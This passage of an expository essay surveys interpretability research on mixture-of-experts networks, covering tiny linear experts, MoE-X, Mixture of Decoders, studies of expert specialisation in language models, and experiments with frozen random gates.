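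Most of the processing may also happen in the network below the experts. *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022) describes image models whose experts matched particular classes strongly only in the last few layers and did not specialise at all in the early ones.

### Depth multiplies the formulas

Suppose each of $L$ layers picks one of $K$ linear experts. Each sequence of choices produces one combined formula, so the network can have up to $K^L$ combined formulas. With 8 experts in each of 4 layers, a reader has 32 expert formulas to learn, but there can be up to 4,096 combined formulas. With 64 experts in each of 16 layers, the maximum is about $8 \times 10^{28}$.

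A network can be impossible to survey even if every layer is trivial. Let each layer take a number between 0 and 1 and apply one of two experts:

$$T(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12, \\ 2 - 2x & \text{if } x > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

Ten of these layers in a row produce 1,024 linear pieces, each with a slope of $+1{,}024$ or $-1{,}024$. At $x = 0.300$ the network's output is 0.8 and the slope is $-1{,}024$. The local formula gives $-0.224$ for an input of 0.301, but that input falls in the next piece, where the output is $+0.224$. The formula is exact within its own piece, which covers less than a thousandth of the input range.

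Depth also lengthens the formulas. If every output of a layer depends on only three of the layer's inputs, an output after four layers can depend on 81 of the original inputs.

Trained networks may be less tangled than this worst case. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) kept a small set of the earlier signals feeding into a neuron, replaced the rest with their averages, and found that the neuron's activity stayed close to the original. This makes it more practical to trace one neuron backwards, but a reader still has to do so layer by layer.

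### Experts made of a single neuron

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) replaces the feedforward part with a huge number of experts, each a single linear neuron.

Neuron $i$ reduces a token's vector $z$ to one number by multiplying it by the vector $w_i^{\text{in}}$, then multiplies that number by an output vector $w_i^{\text{out}}$. The gate computes a score $g_i$ for each neuron, keeps the eight largest and sets the rest to zero. The output is

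$$y = \sum_{i:\, g_i \neq 0} g_i\, w_i^{\text{out}} \big(w_i^{\text{in}\top} z\big).$$

The full layer adds up the outputs of 16 such groups, called channels, so each token uses 128 neurons. In one of the larger configurations, each channel has 10,000 neurons and a token uses 0.08 per cent of the layer's neurons.

To avoid the slow work of scoring 10,000 neurons one by one, the gate arranges them in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns. It computes a score for each row and column, 200 in all, and scores each neuron by adding the scores of its row and column. It can then find the eight best neurons by looking only where the eight best rows and columns cross.

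Schug points out that the layer is linear once the gate's weights are fixed. But those weights depend on the input. Each score is linear in $z$, so a neuron's contribution is a product of two linear functions. For example, if the input is a single number, the gate's weight is $g = z$ and the neuron computes $3z$, then the output is $3z^2$. At $z = 2$ the weight is 2, and the formula with that weight fixed has a slope of 6, while the true slope is 12. Soft routing causes the same mismatch in small mixtures, and here it occurs even while the gate keeps the same eight neurons.

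Schug compared the design with two dense feedforward layers and two other mixtures, giving each the same number of training operations. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The tiny experts were competitive at all four budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. These budgets are very small for language models. Training times can also differ even when the number of operations is the same, because current chips are designed for dense calculations.

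Surprisingly, the experts worked best without a nonlinearity. At the largest budget, a model with 1.2 billion parameters had a perplexity of 18.19, and adding any of three standard nonlinear functions raised it to between 20.64 and 21.09. Schug concludes that selecting the neurons makes the network nonlinear enough. Multiplying by the scores probably helps too.

To study interpretability, Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The analysis records the gate's weights for each token and looks for other tokens with similar weights, without reading the neurons' coefficients. Names formed one cluster, with pronouns nearby, and the forms of "to be" formed another. In a sentence about a dog, the neurons active for "dog" resembled those active for other animals. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no apparent connection in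 meaning.

A further test checked whether the selected neurons affect what the model recalls. Schug took pairs of prompts such as "The turtle was", where the stories suggest "slow", and copied the gate's weights from one prompt into the other. Let $m$ be the model's score for the original adjective minus its score for the other noun's adjective. The effect of the swap is

$$\frac{m_{\text{swapped}} - m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{original}}},$$

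which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model behaves as it does on the other prompt. For example, if $m$ is 4 for the original prompt, $-4$ for the other and 2 after the swap, the effect is 0.25.

The gate's choices influenced recall, but the measured effects were only moderate. They were larger at the noun than at the last word before the answer. Swapping the weights in the second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but swapping them in all four layers had a much larger one, so no single layer explains the gate's influence. Schug suggests that the model may also store such simple facts in its embeddings.

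Schug also notes that fixing the gate weights, attention patterns and normalisation for one text turns the whole transformer, up to its final softmax, into a linear formula plus a constant. This is the closest a language model comes to the city's price formulas, but the terms in this formula are coordinates of embeddings, and changing one word can change every coefficient.

### Wide layers with few active units

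Other researchers look for readable units instead of readable formulas. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as a legal phrase and a cooking term. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that this happens less in wide, sparse layers, where each concept can have its own neuron and few neurons are active at once. A mixture of experts can provide such a layer with relatively little computation. Eight experts with 2,048 hidden units each form a layer of 16,384 units, of which only 4,096 can be active if the gate picks two experts.

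Their model, MoE-X, makes two changes to a standard mixture. Its experts use ReLUs, so that many units are off, and its gate favours the experts that it expects to have the fewest active units. If the inputs to an expert's $D$ units have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and follow a bell curve, the expected number of active units is

$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 2,048 units and a mean one standard deviation below zero, that is about 325 units. The gate estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the expert's weights, so it doesn't have to run every expert.

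Yang and colleagues tested interpretability on chess, where the correct concepts are known. They trained models on the written moves of 16 million games, then checked whether hidden units corresponded to facts about the board. "Coverage" is the F1 score of the unit that best detects each fact, averaged over all the facts. F1 combines the share of a unit's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. "Reconstruction" measures how well the units together recover the board. Both range from 0 to 1. All the models had nearly the same error in predicting moves.

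| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER (single-neuron experts) | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Standard mixture (Switch) | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Standard mixture with the new gate | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Standard mixture with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The standard mixture accounts for nearly all of the improvement in coverage and more than half of that in reconstruction. Most of the rest comes from the ReLUs, and the new gate adds little. ReLUs alone are not enough, since a dense model with ReLUs scored only 0.312 and 0.581.

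PEER's result is a reason for caution about tiny experts like Schug's, which are based on PEER and use the same kind of grid. Yang and colleagues suspect the grid is the problem, because neurons in the same row share part of their score, so the gate cannot select them independently. Schug removed PEER's nonlinearities but did not run the chess test, so it is unclear whether the linear version would do better.

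For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe each of 1,000 hidden units from examples, then had a language model use the description to guess which new passages activate the unit. On this test, the small version of MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's hidden activity as a combination of a few features, and the medium version did better. Passing GPT-2's hidden activity through the autoencoder raised its perplexity from 22.83 to 31.60. MoE-X doesn't need that step, and its perplexity was 19.42, slightly worse than the standard mixture's 18.36. GPT-2 is a weak comparison for both mixtures because it used 124 million parameters per token and they used 180 million.

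Newer work supports using wide, sparse layers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied a similar description test to 100 neurons. A wide layer that keeps only its strongest neurons active scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an equally wide dense layer and 0.5 for guessing.

A good description of a unit is a post hoc summary, usually written by another black box. It only predicts when the unit is active and gives no formula for the unit's effect on the answer. The choice of experts in MoE-X is also unlikely to have a clear meaning, since the gate selects experts for having few active units, whatever the topic of the text.

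### Replacing a layer that is already trained

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) replaces the dense layers of existing language models, because training a new model is expensive. Earlier replacements, called transcoders, are very wide layers with few active neurons. Each active neuron can add only a multiple of one fixed vector, so 32 active neurons can produce outputs in at most 32 dimensions, while the layer's output has 768 even in the smallest GPT-2. This makes the original layer hard to imitate.

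Their Mixture of Decoders uses whole matrices as experts:

$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n W_n^\top z, \qquad W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n).$$

Here $z$ holds the layer's hidden units and $a_n$ is the gate's weight, which is zero for all but a few experts. All the experts share the matrix $D$, and expert $n$ rescales the columns of $D$ with its own vector $c_n$. If no entry of $c_n$ is zero, expert $n$ can reach as many output directions as $D$ can. Sharing $D$ also saves memory. In GPT-2, 21,490 separate matrices would need about 51 billion parameters per layer, while the shared version, including the gate, needs 37.7 million.

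Oldfield and colleagues tested the replacement in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, using as many as 86,015 experts in a layer. At every level of sparsity, it preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders of the same size. On 34 probing and steering tests of interpretability, though, the two methods did about equally well. The probing tests checked whether a single expert's weight could identify, for example, sports news. In the steering tests, the researchers amplified one expert at a time, let the model continue the phrase "Let's talk about", and had two other language models judge whether the ten resulting texts shared a theme.

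Each expert is linear only in the hidden units, which a dense nonlinear layer computes from the token's vector. In GPT-2, one expert's matrix has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, or about 2.4 million coefficients. Nobody reads these coefficients, and the tests instead cover when an expert is active and what happens when someone amplifies it.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar result with experts that are linear in the token's vector itself. In preliminary work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, their smallest mixtures imitated a layer better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. They could often tell what activated an expert, such as full stops or Spanish text. Working out what an expert's matrix did was harder, even after they translated its inputs and outputs into learned features. Tracing how features influence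 each other on a particular text helped more, but some experts still had no clear role.

In the tabular mixtures with neural gates, a reader could follow the selected formula but not why the gate selected it. In these language models, by contrast, the gate's behaviour is easier to describe than the expert's formula.

### Do the experts in ordinary language models have jobs?

Many large language models already contain mixtures of experts for efficiency. If their experts had recognisable jobs, a reader could learn something from the gate's choices without the model being specially designed for it. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) examined 12 models, some dense and some with experts, and tested how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of computer code. Neurons inside experts often detected a concept almost perfectly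 and consistently beat those in dense models, particularly when the model used a small share of its experts for each token.

The comparison somewhat favours mixtures. Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer or expert, and a mixture has many more experts than a dense model has layers. They also tested each expert only on tokens the gate had sent to it, so the gate had already done some of the sorting.

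They then had a language model describe what several hundred whole experts do. They tested each description by using it to predict which passages activate the expert, in a set of ten that do and ten that don't. Most F1 scores were above 0.8, which is good but less impressive than it sounds, because answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. Some experts have very narrow jobs. One closes brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), another completes chemical suffixes, and a third responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform small, specific tasks instead of covering broad subjects such as biology.

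To test whether the descriptions predict an expert's influence, the researchers wrote new sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE, a model that uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word, which means little more than that it was active. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive 80 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for a randomly chosen expert. The test is still useful because the experts were regularly active on the sentences written for them, which would rarely happen by chance.

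*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) casts more doubt on specialization. When different models answered the same question, their experts overlapped by about 60 per cent, no more than for entirely different questions. In deeper layers, unrelated texts activated nearly the same experts. These findings are evidence against experts that specialize in broad subjects, but experts could still have narrow jobs, such as handling commas or closing brackets, which appear in texts on any subject. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that, in a model with very small experts, 86 per cent of the experts used for the same token differed between contexts.

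### Gates that learned nothing

An expert can have a recognisable role even if the gate was never trained. Smithline and Mascioli tested how much a learned gate matters in single-layer transformers. One task was to add 7 to a three-digit number, digit by digit. They trained some mixtures normally and others with a gate that kept its random starting coefficients. Every network learned the task perfectly. The researchers then removed the output of the feedforward part, which contains the experts, and counted how many digits the rest of the network still got right.

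| Feedforward part during training | Digits correct after its removal |
|---|---|
| Dense | 11.9% |
| Dense, as narrow as one expert | 23.7% |
| Four experts, learned gate | 44.3% |
| Four experts, frozen random gate | 49.1% |

With experts, the attention part had learned to do much more of the computation than in the dense network. The random gate had the same effect as the learned one, since the difference between 44.3 and 49.1 per cent is well within the variation between runs, so splitting the layer into small experts was enough to cause the shift. Explaining such a network through its experts will therefore miss more of the computation than explaining a dense network through the same layer left unsplit.

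This experiment does not show that learned gates are useless or that experts have no distinct roles. On addition modulo 113, mixtures with a learned gate generalised in all five runs, after about 10,000 passes through the data. With a random gate, four of the five runs generalised, after about 33,000 passes. *Self-Routing* (2026) found that random routing was substantially worse in language models the size of GPT-2. However, a gate with no parameters of its own used part of the token's vector directly as the scores and did about as well as a learned gate, because the vector already contained the useful information.

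Even a frozen random gate can produce experts that are easy to describe. If the gate is linear, similar vectors get similar scores and tend to go to the same expert, and the rest of the network can adapt to this division during training. A description such as "closes brackets" might then fit an expert perfectly, although the gate's coefficients are random. Those coefficients would still explain each choice exactly, but the gate would have learned nothing about brackets.

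Herbst and colleagues compared their experts with hypothetical experts that receive a random sample of tokens, which is an easy standard to beat. A stricter test would be to train the same language model with a frozen random gate, describe its experts in the same way and compare the scores. If the scores were similar, the descriptions would reflect the token vectors more than the gate. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as tentative and testing them by removing experts and trying unfamiliar text.
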